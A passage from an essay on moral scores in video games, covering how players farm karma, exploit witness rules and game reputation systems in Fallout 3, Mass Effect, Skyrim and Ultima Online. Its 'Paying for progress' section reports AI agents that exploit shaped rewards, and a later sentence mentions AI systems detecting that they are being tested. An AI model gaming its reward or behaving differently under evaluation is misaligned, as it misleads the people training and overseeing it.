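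Some of those choices meant little even without the upgrades. Early on, Cole can share food with hungry citizens or keep it for himself. Zoss (2010), in *Ethics 101*, points out that this isn't a real choice because Cole never needs to eat. The only reason to keep the food is to earn evil karma.

Sucker Punch had tried a neutral path and dropped it. Destructoid's *Neutral karma, not in inFamous because no one cared about it* quotes the game's director, Nate Fox, as explaining that "No one cared about the middle." Players may prefer to be saints or villains, but if the neutral path had weaker powers than the other two, they also had a practical reason to avoid it. We can't tell from this remark whether it did.

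High ranks also gave players room to misbehave. Blast Magazine's reviewer found that at a certain level of good or evil, players had enough karma to choose whatever they liked. Someone who had spent 80% of the story as a champion of the people could take an evil path, and the people would still treat Cole as their champion. By 2011, fans had told Sucker Punch that some choices felt too mechanical, and in PlayStation Blog's *What Goes Around Comes Around* (2011), the studio promised that the sequel would be fairer to players who stayed neutral or changed sides.

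The science-fiction game *Mass Effect 2* (2010) avoids one problem with *Fallout 3*'s karma, because a kind act doesn't erase a cruel one. Its hero, Commander Shepard, earns Paragon points for charm and decency and Renegade points for bullying. UHS's *Mass Effect 2 Hints* explains that these are separate scores and can only go up. But the scores also determine which persuasive lines Shepard can use. Without the right line, for example, Shepard may be unable to settle a fight between two crew members and keep the loyalty of both.

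A player's guide by Ieldra (2016), in *Mass Effect 2*, describes how the test works. When Shepard enters an area for the first time, the program adds all the Paragon points available there to a running maximum, and does the same for Renegade points. A Paragon line becomes available if

Paragon points earned ÷ Paragon points available so far ≥ *r*,

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set for that conversation. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and Shepard has earned 130 of the 200 points available. The ratio is 0.65, so Shepard can use the line. Shepard then steps into a new city that offers another 50 points. The ratio drops to 130 ÷ 250, or 0.52, and the line is gone, although Shepard has done nothing except arrive. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

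Players who wanted both kinds of line therefore planned their travels around the denominator, the number of points available in the areas they had visited. Ieldra advises them to stay out of the major cities until they have dealt with certain difficult conversations, and to wear the Death Mask, which boosts the scores. Ieldra also suggests picking up Renegade points in unimportant conversations where the rude answer does little harm. Importing a character from the first game can provide 190 points on each scale, enough to pass every test until the areas visited offer more than that. Ieldra admits that this compromises the role-playing and that "there's no way around that".

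Patrick Weekes, a writer at the game's developer, BioWare, later acknowledged that many players had felt obliged to play a pure Paragon to avoid losing lines of dialogue. In *Mass Effect 3's reputation system explained*, Senior describes how the next game adds the Paragon and Renegade scores together and offers new lines as the total passes four marks on a bar. Players could now be kind to one person and brutal to the next without losing lines, but the combined score only shows how much Shepard has done, not whether Shepard is good or bad. Players still had marks to reach, and Weekes in effect advised them to farm points, suggesting that anyone just short of a mark before an important mission might go and do "a couple of side-quests first".

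### Crimes without witnesses

The fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim* (2011) records crimes as a bounty on the player. According to CreationKit Wiki's *Crime*, a page for people who modify the game, the game records a crime only if a character who reports crimes witnesses it. Players discovered that they could put a bucket or basket over a shopkeeper's head and steal the stock. The container blocks the shopkeeper's line of sight, so no one witnesses the theft and the game doesn't record it.

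The Escapist's *Skyrim's Bucket Robbery Is a Testament to Player Creativity* considers two possible fixes and finds that both would make the game worse. If touching a character with an object counted as an attack, guards would arrest players for knocking things over. If characters could see through objects, nobody could hide behind a barrel. The rule that objects block sight is sensible, but the designers hadn't considered that someone might wear the barrel.

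The same developer, Bethesda, fixed this in *Starfield* (2023), where shopkeepers notice thefts even with buckets on their heads. Lifting an item in front of a shopkeeper now also counts as theft, but pushing it with another object does not. So players picked up a bin in a back room while nobody was looking, carried it out, and used it to push a rifle off the table and along the floor until it was out of sight. The Escapist's *How to Steal Things With a Bucket in Starfield* reports that the shopkeeper doesn't object.

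In *Skyrim*, a player's bounty disappears if they kill the last witness before the guards arrive. The bounty for murder is 1,000 gold, according to UESP, a fan wiki for the series. But a player who steals a cup in front of one person and then kills that person owes nothing for either crime, as long as there are no other witnesses, including horses and farm animals. Deaths by drowning or falling don't count as murder, even when the player causes them.

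Under a separate rule, the victim of a theft may hire thugs to attack the player even if nobody saw the theft, according to UESP's *Skyrim:Steal, Thugs hunt player*. This makes stealing riskier, but the game doesn't explain how the victim knows who did it. A bug also let people hire thugs after the player had killed them, including a warrior whose heart the player had stolen.

Players could earn high moral scores with bad motives because games rarely recorded why they acted. In *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?*, Heron and Belford (2014) give the example of *Fallout: New Vegas*, where killing raiders called Fiends earns good karma even if the player just enjoys killing. They know of only one game that seriously tried to record attitudes. In *Alter Ego*, a life simulator from the 1980s, players choose a mood as well as an action, and doing something "mischievously" gets a different response from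 doing it "maliciously". This adds useful information when players answer honestly, but a player who wants a high score can fake whichever mood scores best.

### Trying every answer

Saved games let players see the consequences of a choice before committing to it, and the score included only the choice they kept. Ieldra advises *Mass Effect 2* players to save before a conversation, explore the possibilities and then replay it as they prefer.

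Reloading makes a good score weaker evidence that a player understood the game's moral situations. Suppose a game has ten conversations, each with three possible answers, only one of which earns points. Someone who guesses will get all ten right about once in 59,000 attempts, so a perfect score is good evidence of understanding if the player answered each conversation only once. But a player who reloads after every bad answer will get a perfect score without understanding any of the situations. A delayed verdict, like the trial in *Chrono Trigger*, makes reloading for a better score tedious but still possible.

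Reloading can also make a score more accurate. Ieldra suggests it because the short labels in the game's menu often hide the tone of what Shepard will say. A Renegade line may be less nasty than its label, or a Paragon line less naive, so players who judge by the labels may reject an answer they would have been happy to give. Heron describes a scene in *The Walking Dead* (2012) that gives players only moments to decide which of two people to save. Heron misread the controls and saved the wrong one, and the game offered no way to explain the mistake. A designer who prevents reloading to stop cheating will also prevent honest players from correcting their mistakes.

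### Paying for progress

People who train AI systems have also had trouble with farming. A system rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, and so never learn anything. Programmers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that they had rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but hadn't punished it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024) gives the example of a soccer robot that earns points for getting the ball and "vibrates" against it without ever trying to score.

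Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The programmer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*, meaning every situation the system can be in. A higher potential marks a more promising situation. When an action takes the system from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

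Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential, so moving to a better state earns points and moving back loses the same number.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that must travel along a row of four positions to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each step subtracts 1 point, to encourage speed.

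| Extra reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential rises by 3 at each position | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can score more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. With potentials, each step forward earns the same bonus, but going back cancels it, so each round trip loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus.

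The cancellation works for a loop of any length. If the system passes through states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ and then returns to *s*₁, its extra rewards (with γ = 1) are

[Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … + [Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*ₙ)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once. If γ is less than 1, the extra rewards from a single loop may not sum to exactly zero, but over an endless run the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₁), whatever the system does.

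This is why the best policy, or way of choosing actions, stays the same. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. With the extra rewards, this becomes *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). The potential Φ(*s*) is subtracted from the value of every action available in that state, so the best action is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, connected the method to changing a learner's initial estimates of how good its options are. The potentials influence what the learner tries first, and experience can correct initial estimates that are wrong.

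Suppose *Fallout 3* used a rule like this, and each beggar who isn't thirsty added 5 to the potential. A player who gave a thirsty beggar a bottle of water would earn 5 points, then lose them when the beggar got thirsty again. After twenty bottles, once the beggar was thirsty again, the player would have no net gain. To keep the points, the player would have to find the beggar a permanent supply of water.

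But the rule also cancels penalties. Suppose γ is 0.99, and a designer assigns a potential of −1,000 to every state in which Megaton no longer exists and 0 to every other state. A player who blows up the town immediately loses 990 points, but then gains 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points on every later step. Discounted back to the moment of the explosion, these gains add up to exactly 990 points, which cancels the penalty. If the fee for destroying Megaton made that the best plan before the designer added the penalty, it remains the best plan afterward.

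Potential-based shaping therefore stops farming, but it can't turn a harmful goal into a good one. It helps a system reach a goal that somebody has already chosen. A designer who wants mass murder to be a bad strategy has to build that into the original reward, and the theorem doesn't show how to do so.

### Three rules for making crimes harder to pay off

Game designers usually want a moral score to change what players aim for, so they need rules that penalize some wrongs permanently. Here is how three possible rules compare with simple addition in the invented game, where a gift adds 5 points and a murder subtracts 100.

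| Rule | Getting back to zero after one murder |
|---|---|
| Simple addition | 20 gifts |
| Each gift earns 80% as much as the last | Impossible with gifts alone, which can never total more than 25 points |
| The score can recover by at most 5 points a day | 20 gifts on 20 different days |
| A murder bars the player from a good score for ever | Impossible |

Diminishing returns encourage players to do several kinds of good deed. If the game has five kinds, each worth 5 points at first and less each time that kind is repeated, a murderer can get back to zero with 37 deeds spread across them. The designer also has to decide whether giving water and giving food are the same kind of deed. Meanwhile, someone who sincerely brings water to the same thirsty person every day gets less than 0.7 of a point for the tenth bottle, although it does as much good as the first.

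*inFamous* used a stricter limit. Its karma bar stops moving at a certain point until the player advances the story, apparently to keep players from reaching the top rank too soon. According to the fan wiki, players on the evil path hit this limit quickly through random destruction. After that, attacking another bystander doesn't change their karma. The sequel removed the limit, so players could grind as much as they liked.

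Making a moral score recover slowly works only if waiting is a burden for the player, and in many role-playing games a character can sleep through twenty days in a few minutes. Slow recovery also keeps players near the bottom of the scale for longer. If the scale has a floor, as *Fallout 3*'s does at −1,000, a player who has reached it can commit more crimes without lowering their score. The longer an accidental crime takes to work off, the more tempting it is to reload an earlier save.

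Permanent consequences stop players from paying to escape them, but they treat players who have reformed the same as players who have only bought back their score. In *Fallout 3*, the Regulators hunt any player whose karma has ever been evil, and Talon Company mercenaries hunt any player whose karma has ever been good, even if that karma later changes. So donating 1,000 caps to the church in Rivet City won't get rid of the Regulators, but neither will a sincere change of heart. A player who has been both good and evil may have to fight both groups at once.

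An absolute prohibition needs an exact boundary, and players can stop just short of it. The "Childkiller" label in the first *Fallout* is permanent, but Schulzke notes that it applies only to players who have killed three or more children. A prohibition also has no further effect once a player has broken it. The last evil choice in *inFamous* locks Cole into the rank "Truly Infamous" for the rest of the game, so karma gives the player no reason to hold back afterwards.

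Permanence also makes the designers' own mistakes more serious. At Tenpenny Tower, a player who kills Roy Phillips to save the tenants loses karma but can earn it back. Under an absolute ban on murdering anyone with the wrong tag, that player could never be good again. The designers would need to be very sure which acts to ban, and the *Fallout 3* team had trouble agreeing about much smaller ones. Emil Pagliarulo, one of the game's designers, told Zoss that somebody would bring a situation to a meeting as morally neutral and a colleague would call it clearly good or clearly evil. They also debated whether making a child cry is evil or "just funny".

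## Does showing people a moral score change what they choose?

The players who published tricks for farming karma had gone looking for them, so they may not be typical. Other players might ignore a moral score, or think harder about a choice because of it. *In Defence of Alignment Systems* (Sarian, 2024) sums up the critics' view that a score turns moral choice into a "cynical numbers game". According to these critics, players stop asking which option is right and instead work out which one the developer considers good, then pick whichever moves their score in the direction they want. Heron and Belford think the name "morality systems" is misleading and would prefer "choice systems".

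Defenders of moral scores think the scores can make players more thoughtful. Karen Schrier, whose work Formosa and colleagues discuss, argues that even crude feedback such as karma points shows players which values are built into the game and lets them reflect on the effects of their choices. Schulzke, who had already defended *Fallout 3*'s karma, argued in a 2020 book that simply having a score encourages people to approach a game morally. He would score choices where the good option is obvious and leave difficult ones unscored. Peter Christiansen thinks the problem is how games present their scores. He would write choices so that players can't see in advance how their score will change and are surprised when it does.

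Both sides could be right about different players, or about the same player at different moments. Suppose a game offers 15 good points for leaving a sleeping man's wallet alone. One of Sicart's reactive players leaves it to get the points. A reflective player leaves it because the man would wake up without his money. Both make the same choice, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to award the points for stealing the wallet instead.

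### A game with the labels reversed

A team at Macquarie University in Sydney built its own game to study this question, because commercial games give researchers little chance to alter the morality meter. *The Great Fire* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) describes the project and shares its name with the game. The player controls Frankie, an usher at a cinema in a small Australian town in the 1940s, who must deal with a vengeful psychopath called Harry. The game takes about half an hour and includes eight major decisions. The first, whether to accept a free sausage, is unscored practice. In each of the other seven, one option is labelled "+15 Good" and the other "+15 Evil". A meter at the top of the screen starts at zero and can reach 100 in either direction, so a player who chooses the same label all seven times will fill it.

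The researchers first decided which option in each pair was "intuitive", meaning immediately compelling to most people.

| Decision | Intuitive option |
|---|---|
| Steal Mick's wallet while he sleeps | Don't steal |
| Kick a harmless dog | Don't kick it |
| Call a coin toss | Heads |
| Trip Andy over and steal his wallet | Don't steal |
| Pull a lever that saves three children and kills another | Pull the lever |
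| Hang Frankie's boss, Mr Feros, by kicking away his chair, to save three strangers | Don't kick the chair |
| Shoot Harry after his capture | Hand him over to the police |

For the thefts and the shooting, they picked the option that the main moral theories all support. The lever and the chair are versions of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about killing one person to save several. Earlier studies had found that most people will pull a lever to do this but won't kill someone with their own hands. Heads was an arbitrary choice, to see whether people would follow a meaningless label.

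One version of the meter labelled the intuitive options good. Another reversed every label, so that kicking the dog earned 15 good points. A separate group of 42 students played without any meter or labels. Most chose the intuitive option every time except with Mr Feros, where they split evenly.

The labels changed what people chose. Among 89 players, those with the ordinary meter made more intuitive choices overall than those with the reversed one. If the labels had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. In *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games*, Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) compared three versions of the meter with the game without one. Players generally ignored the meter when the moral choice was straightforward, but it could influence them when the choice was ambiguous.

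The reversed meter is better evidence about straightforward choices. When most people already refuse to steal, an ordinary meter can change few people's choices. The reversed meter could have changed many more, but it did not lead those people to steal.

About 10% of players stole anyway, according to *Good vs evil*, an article from the university (Thwaites, 2023), which describes them as willing to "do anything to win". But Malcolm Ryan, the researcher it quotes, said only that about 10% will always choose to steal, and players had other reasons for stealing. Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 students who had played the game. One excused stealing from the rich because they could afford it, and another thought the story might be boring otherwise. Some of the 10% were probably playing only to win, but the figure doesn't show how many.

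The interviews also show that people used the same meter differently. Twelve of the students had played with the ordinary meter and 13 with the reversed one. The researchers sorted what the students said about the meter into four themes.

| How players described the meter | Ordinary meter | Reversed meter |
|---|---|---|
| As a moral guide | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| As a score | 18.5% | 41.6% |
| As something they ignored or rejected | About half | About half |

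These are percentages of remarks, so a talkative player counts for more than a quiet one, and people may be wrong about why they did something. Still, the contrast is large and suggests that a designer can make players reactive by giving them a meter they can't take seriously. One student with the reversed meter knew that stealing was probably wrong, saw that it earned good points and thought, "why not?" Another chose every option labelled good, including kicking the dog, and cited the meter to defend these choices.

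Few players obeyed the meter in this way. Players with both meters mostly explained their choices in moral terms, and many switched between reflective and reactive play. Someone might agonise over Mr Feros but follow the meter on the coin toss, because they had no other reason to prefer heads or tails. Not everyone who used the meter as a score wanted a high one. Some tried to stay near zero, and one was happy with any total slightly on the good side.

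### Why a good record made the meter persuasive

Ryan and colleagues found that the meter influenced players' ambiguous choices as long as it had agreed with their moral intuitions earlier in the game. This is probably because players used the easy choices to test the meter. They already knew that stealing from Mick was wrong, so they could use the label on that choice to judge whether to trust the meter.

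Suppose a player thinks the meter is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to label choices at random, which would make it right half the time. The player should then give any one label a 70% chance of being right. If the player is 99% sure that stealing from Mick is wrong, seeing it labeled good should lower that confidence only to about 98%, which is far too little to change the decision.

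Now suppose the meter agrees with the player about Mick's wallet, the dog and Andy's wallet. If the player treats those three answers as certain, the chance that the meter gives sound advice rises to

(0.5 × 0.9³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.85.

The player should now expect the next label to be right about 84% of the time. Someone who is evenly torn about killing Mr Feros has no better guide, so the label can decide the choice. If the meter had got all three easy cases wrong, the chance that it is reliable would be under 1%, and its label for killing Mr Feros would be only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss.

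The critics could argue that players cared about their totals, but that alone wouldn't explain why the reversed meter had less influence than the ordinary one, since its points were worth the same. At least one student did treat one of the hardest choices in the story as a numbers game. This student, who had the ordinary meter, reached Mr Feros with 75 points. Killing him would take away 15, while sparing him would bring the total to 90, "so close to a hundred".

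Players also respond to information that earns no points. Another version of *The Great Fire* showed the percentage of earlier players who had chosen each option. Players tended to follow the majority when a decision was ambiguous, as they had followed the meter. *The Impact of Social Proof on Moral Decision-Making in Video Games* manipulated these percentages to make different options look popular and test whether players followed.

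Christensen and Jakobsen, in *How Knowledge of the Player Character's Alignment Affect Decision Making*, tested a character's thoughts instead of a score. Their 467 participants played a treasure hunter and made ten choices about whether to pursue more treasure. One group read the hunter's thoughts before each choice, and the other didn't. In six cases the hunter had misgivings, for example about taking a wedding ring. People who read the misgivings were significantly more likely to give up the treasure, even though collecting treasure was the goal of the game. In some of the cases where the hunter approved, people who read the thoughts were also more likely to take it. So a designer can influence players with written reasons as well as with a number, although this experiment didn't compare the two.

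Trusting a meter because it got the easy cases right can be a mistake. Almost any designer knows that kicking a harmless dog is wrong, so getting that right is little evidence of good judgement about killing one person to save three. The researchers chose their label for Mr Feros from studies of what most people find intuitive, and they made up the one for the coin toss. One student distinguished between an easy label and a contestable one, reasoning that killing Mr Feros might be evil in Kant's morality, but "I'm a Consequentialist, so I'm going to ignore that."

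These results complicate Schulzke's proposal to score the obvious choices and leave the difficult ones unscored, because the meter would be missing from the choices it influences most. That suits a designer who wants players to make up their own minds, but not one who hopes the meter will improve their decisions.

*The Great Fire* also leaves part of the critics' case untested. Its score doesn't appear to unlock powers or endings, so the experiments mainly show the effect of a moral label. Critics have been at least as worried about games such as *inFamous*, where points unlock things players want.

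### Are players good because of the score?

In commercial games, most people choose to be good, at least the first time they play. Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, had 75 people fill in a questionnaire about their moral values, then recorded them playing the first act of *Fallout 3* and analysed every moral decision. Most players made moral choices and treated the characters much as they would treat real people. Their questionnaire answers predicted some of the differences between players. Players who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but enjoyed the game just as much.

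Andrew Weaver told Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012) that the people who played immorally were experienced players making strategic decisions. They might kill a character for money to make their own character stronger. Someone who valued authority over justice might obey an order that seemed wrong, but such values mattered less to people whose aim was to beat the game. Weaver also said that when a choice only shifts a naughty-or-nice bar without changing the story, it becomes "a technical decision to move the gauge".

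This supports the idea that players become more reactive as they learn how a game works. It can't show whether *Fallout 3*'s karma made anyone better or worse, because every participant played with it. The link between players' choices and their real values is also uncertain. In *(A)morally Demanding Game?*, Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019) tested 115 undergraduates with a game built for the study. These students too made mostly kind choices, usually in four to six seconds, but how much morality mattered to them in real life didn't predict what they chose.

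Lange (2014), in *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, surveyed 1,067 players and found that many wait until a later playthrough to be evil. Among those who play games with moral choices more than once, 63% said they were good the first time and 9% evil. The second time, 49% were evil, 35% neutral and 16% good. One respondent described playing first as "the lawful good hero" and then as "the chaotic evil backstabber". Lange recruited people through Twitter, Reddit and a games blog, and 88% of them were men, so the exact percentages may not apply to players in general.

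Respondents didn't seem to be playing only for rewards. Of them, 82% said the story was their main motivation, and 43% had refused to do something in a game because they found it too vile. Many wouldn't set off the bomb in *Fallout 3*. But rewards still mattered to people who wanted to judge each case separately. They complained about the locked dialogue in *Mass Effect* and about how weak neutral characters are in *inFamous*. Visible scores may therefore have affected how consistently people behaved more than whether they chose good or evil.

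Player statistics seem to offer much larger samples. In 2020 John Ebenger, a former BioWare designer, tweeted that "something like 92%" of *Mass Effect* players chose Paragon, the good side. He added that the team had put a lot of work into the Renegade content too, according to GameSpot's *Mass Effect Dev Reveals Most Players Refused To Be The Bad Guy*. Formosa and colleagues report that BioWare's published data for *Mass Effect 3* show a smaller majority, with 64.5% Paragon and 35.5% Renegade.

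According to Petitte in *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*, the same release also gave 92% as the share of players who cured the genophage, an engineered disease that keeps an alien species from having many children. Ebenger may have misremembered what this number measured, or may have been recalling separate data about the earlier games.

Even accurate figures could differ this much depending on what was counted. Suppose every player makes 20 choices and picks the Paragon option 13 times. If BioWare counts choices, the result is 65% Paragon. If it counts players by the side they chose more often, the result is 100% Paragon.

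With *Mass Effect 3*, BioWare also stopped rewarding players for sticking to one side. If the tweet was right about the earlier games, their visible scores might have turned many people who leaned towards good into nearly pure Paragons. The two figures can't establish that effect, because the games also had different stories and choices.

Lange points out that repeat players can also skew the totals. Among the survey's replayers, 63% were good the first time, but only about 40% of their first two playthroughs combined were good. Totals can also leave out players who don't finish. Lange cites an estimate that only 42% of *Mass Effect 3* players completed the game, so figures for the final choices would miss more than half of them.

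Statistics from a game with a meter don't show what players would have done without one. The 42 students who played *The Great Fire* with no meter also mostly chose the good options. *Moral Minds in Gaming*, a study of worldwide player statistics for *Detroit: Become Human*, found that players generally tended to behave well, and more so under time pressure. The effect of time pressure would be surprising if players were good mainly because they had worked out what it would earn them.

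### What players lose when the score is hidden

Casas-Roma explains in *The Burden of Choice* how a visible score can spare players some moral thinking. They don't have to remember what they have done, because the game keeps a record they can check. If the game also colours the good and bad replies, as *Mass Effect* does, they don't have to work out who might get hurt. The score becomes one more statistic to adjust, like strength or speed. With a hidden score, players have to pay attention to the people and events in the story.

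But Casas-Roma also warns that without some feedback, players may conclude that their choices don't affect what happens. He suggests giving it within the story, through how characters and places respond. In *Chrono Trigger*, hearing at the trial about the stolen lunch teaches a player more than seeing "−15" would.

Sarian describes a much less obvious rule in the horror game *Blair Witch* (2019). Players who kill monsters, destroy totems and gather collectibles, all of which most games reward, get an ending that presents them as no better than Ellis, the morally dubious man they control. The ending may make players question these habits for the first time, but it comes too late to affect the choices that led to it. Players who would have behaved differently had no clear way of knowing that the game was tracking what they did.

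Christiansen's delayed score is a compromise that can teach players something for the next decision. If players see that they lost points for robbing a poor man, they may leave the next one alone. They may also reload the game and try the other answer, since the score reveals the rule to players who want to exploit it as well as to those who sincerely want to learn it. We can't tell from *The Great Fire* how often each would happen, because its labels appeared before every choice.

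Hiding the score makes both learning and cheating harder, but not necessarily to the same extent. A player who only wants the best ending can look up the rules in a guide, as with *Chrono Trigger*'s trial, while a sincere player who avoids guides to experience the story has to infer them from what happens. Secrecy also works only while people don't realise what is being judged, which is a problem for developers whose AI systems detect signs that they are being tested.

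## What happened when reputation systems had to police thousands of players?

Someone who farms karma in a single-player game spoils only their own game. *Ultima Online*, which Origin released in September 1997, put thousands of people into one fantasy world where they could rob and kill each other, so when its rules misclassified a player, other players suffered.

Raph Koster, the lead designer of *Ultima Online*, deliberately left out *Ultima IV*'s virtues. In *A UO postmortem of sorts*, Koster (2000) explains that the team wanted to challenge players to act ethically, but expected any set of virtue quests to be on a cheat website within a couple of weeks, after which players would be gaming ethics itself. In *What Rough Beast?* (1998), he argued that players who banded together to defend their towns were already practising the virtues "without the training wheels".

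### Leaving the policing to players

Origin made the towns safe and expected players to keep order everywhere else. In *Online Justice Systems*, Derek Sanderson, a designer at a rival company, reports that Koster gave him two reasons. Players of earlier online worlds had resented rules imposed by administrators, and calming everyone who felt wronged took more skilled staff than a large commercial game could afford. Origin had also planned for a much smaller society until about nine months before release, when it raised the target from 300 players to 3,000.

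Gangs soon began waiting at key locations to ambush anyone who travelled without a crowd. Their victims stood naked outside the banks, begging for money to buy new equipment. Some players formed militias to police the game, but Koster told Sanderson that they had too few members and their punishments were too mild.

In *Enforcing social mores online, or policing the virtual world*, Koster explains why the militias had such a hard job. Suppose a village hears that a killer called Black Bart is coming. The residents organise a posse and wait, but he doesn't appear, so they log off. Bart then arrives and kills other players, who never got the warning. If a posse does catch him, he can come back the next day under another name. Koster roughly guessed that such a player would kill 50 characters before anyone stopped him, and that five of the victims and five of their friends would leave the game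 as a result.

### One number for every kind of crime

Players couldn't keep track of the criminals, so Origin had the game do it. Koster's 1998 account presents this as a response to the failure of player policing, but UOGuide's *Client Patch 1.23.41b* (1997) shows that a score called notoriety already existed on 7 September, before the game's release. Over the following months, Origin kept adjusting the score and attaching more consequences to it.

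From 10 October, according to Ultima Online's *Patch Notes for 10/10/1997* (1997), players who clicked on someone could tell from the colour of the name how attacking or robbing that person would affect their own notoriety score. Blue meant the score would fall, red meant it would rise, and gray meant it would stay the same. A month later, players could also switch on a window that asked for confirmation before an attack that would lower their score, though it didn't cover spells or orders to a pet.

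Ultima Online's notoriety system often changed players' scores incorrectly. UO Second Age's *1997 Patch Notes* (1997) list October fixes for scores that rose many times faster than Origin intended, scores that failed to fall, and spells that had no effect on the score. In November, Origin reset everybody's notoriety, partly to help players whose scores had dropped for no apparent reason. The same update, described in Ultima Online's *Patch Notes for 11/12/1997* (1997), made respectable healers refuse to revive the worst offenders. One shrine would still revive anybody, with a message telling scoundrels that this was "in the interests of diversity".

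In December, Origin began letting murdered players choose whether to report their killers, according to Ultima Online's *Patch Notes for 12/09/1997* (1997). A killer with too many reports lost everything in the bank and immediately dropped to the rank of Dread Lord. The confiscated gold went towards a bounty, which another player could collect by killing the outlaw and taking the head to a guard. To make it harder for murderers to collect bounties on each other, Origin required the hunter to have a good reputation and fewer reported murders than the outlaw. Origin also raised the delay for deleting a character from one day to seven. The notes don't give a reason, but the longer wait would have slowed down anyone who wanted to replace a notorious character with a new one.

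In *So Let's Get Practical*, Koster (1998) wrote that notoriety's main flaw was that it "measured different types of behavior on the same scale". Murder, theft, looking through someone's backpack and healing a notorious person all lowered the same number, and killing evil creatures raised it.

As with *Fallout 3*'s karma, a player's total score didn't show which deeds had produced it. A traveller who met a stranger mainly wanted to know whether to run, but a murderer and a persistent thief could have the same score.

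### Counting only murders

On 11 June 1998, Origin replaced notoriety with a narrower reputation system. The colour of a player's name now showed what that player had done, and only one kind of behaviour could turn it red. Sanderson describes the main rules.

| Name colour | Status | How a player gets it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Innocent | Every character starts this way | Attackers become criminals |
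| Gray | Criminal | Attacking, robbing or looting an innocent | Anyone may attack for a short time |
| Red | Murderer | Five or more reported killings of innocent players in a short period | Anyone may attack; no access to shops or the bank |

Koster accepted that a specialised tool would miss other forms of harassment. In exchange, a red name had a fairly clear meaning. Victims could also report whether a killing had been an ambush or the end of a friendly duel, which was information the program lacked.

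The game kept a broader karma score for other deeds, and it was still unreliable. According to Ultima Online's *Patch Notes for 06/11/1998* (1998), killing cows lowered karma, and so did healing someone with less karma than oneself. A character with very high karma would therefore have lost some by healing almost anybody. But karma no longer determined who counted as a murderer. Under the current rules in Ultima Online's *Fame and Karma*, killing evil creatures raises karma, but under Ultima Online's *The Murder System*, players can remove a murder from the count only by spending time in the game or obtaining a pardon. So a player can't cancel a murder by killing monsters. Pardons partly undermine this restriction, since one kind, which players can get by taking part in an organised conflict, clears every murder at once.

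Players soon worked out how many people they could kill before their names turned red. The murder count fell by one after eight hours online, so Sanderson calculated that a player who waited that long between murders could kill indefinitely and keep a blue name. While writing the article, Sanderson was attacked by strangers about once a day for three weeks and died three times.

Origin responded by adding a second count that fell much more slowly. Under the current rules, the short-term count drops by one after 8 hours of play and the long-term count after 40, and another murder restarts both clocks. If a player kills someone every ten hours, the short-term count falls to zero before each new murder, but the long-term count never falls, so the player turns red at the fifth murder, 40 hours after the first. A killer can still stay blue by waiting more than 40 hours between murders, but this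 allows only a fifth as many murders as before. Koster's update to Sanderson's article describes another permanent record, a "ping pong" count of how often a character had gone from blue to red, which made the character permanently red if it got too high.

Other players exploited the rules meant to protect victims. A spell that covers an area with fire harms anyone who walks in, so killers walked into other people's fires on purpose. The program then marked the spellcaster as a criminal, and the killer could attack freely. Some players even let the fire kill them so that they could report the caster for murder. UOGuide's *Noto Killer* describes people who waited for someone to turn gray, or tricked them into it, before attacking. Sanderson's character once turned gray after accidentally hitting a companion, and a stranger killed and robbed the character. Sanderson couldn't report the killer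 because the character was officially a criminal.

These rules were exploitable, and the labels they produced were also hard to interpret. Players could see that a name was gray, but they couldn't tell whether its owner had robbed a traveller, hit a friend by mistake or walked into a trap.

In June 2000, after leaving Origin, Koster wrote that one of the biggest disappointments of *Ultima Online* was that "we never found a way to have the good guys win". Origin eventually opened Trammel, a part of the game where players couldn't attack each other without consent. According to *Raph Koster on Virtual Worlds vs Games (notes)*, a forum post about Koster's essays, the number of users doubled. Other changes may have contributed, but the growth suggests that many people preferred being safe from murder to having a better system for identifying murderers.

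### Letting players rate each other

In August 2000, designers on the MUD-Dev mailing list discussed whether an online world could measure virtue more accurately. Damion Schubert, who was leading work on a successor to *Ultima Online*, began with the example of *Ultima IV*, which tests honesty by whether players pay a blind shopkeeper in full. Once someone publishes that answer on a web page, anyone can earn the title of Honest by pressing the right buttons. This does little harm in a single-player game, but people in an online world might trust a stranger with their belongings because of the title. Schubert thought that if a game couldn't fairly identify honest people, it should at least avoid calling dishonest people honest.

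Matt Chatterley told the MUD-Dev mailing list about a game where certain clerics had attacks that worked only on evil characters. Players who wanted to kill the clerics used items or good deeds to change their own moral alignment to good, murdered their targets, and then changed back to evil. Their alignment was always correct under the game's rules, but other players couldn't use it to predict what they were about to do.

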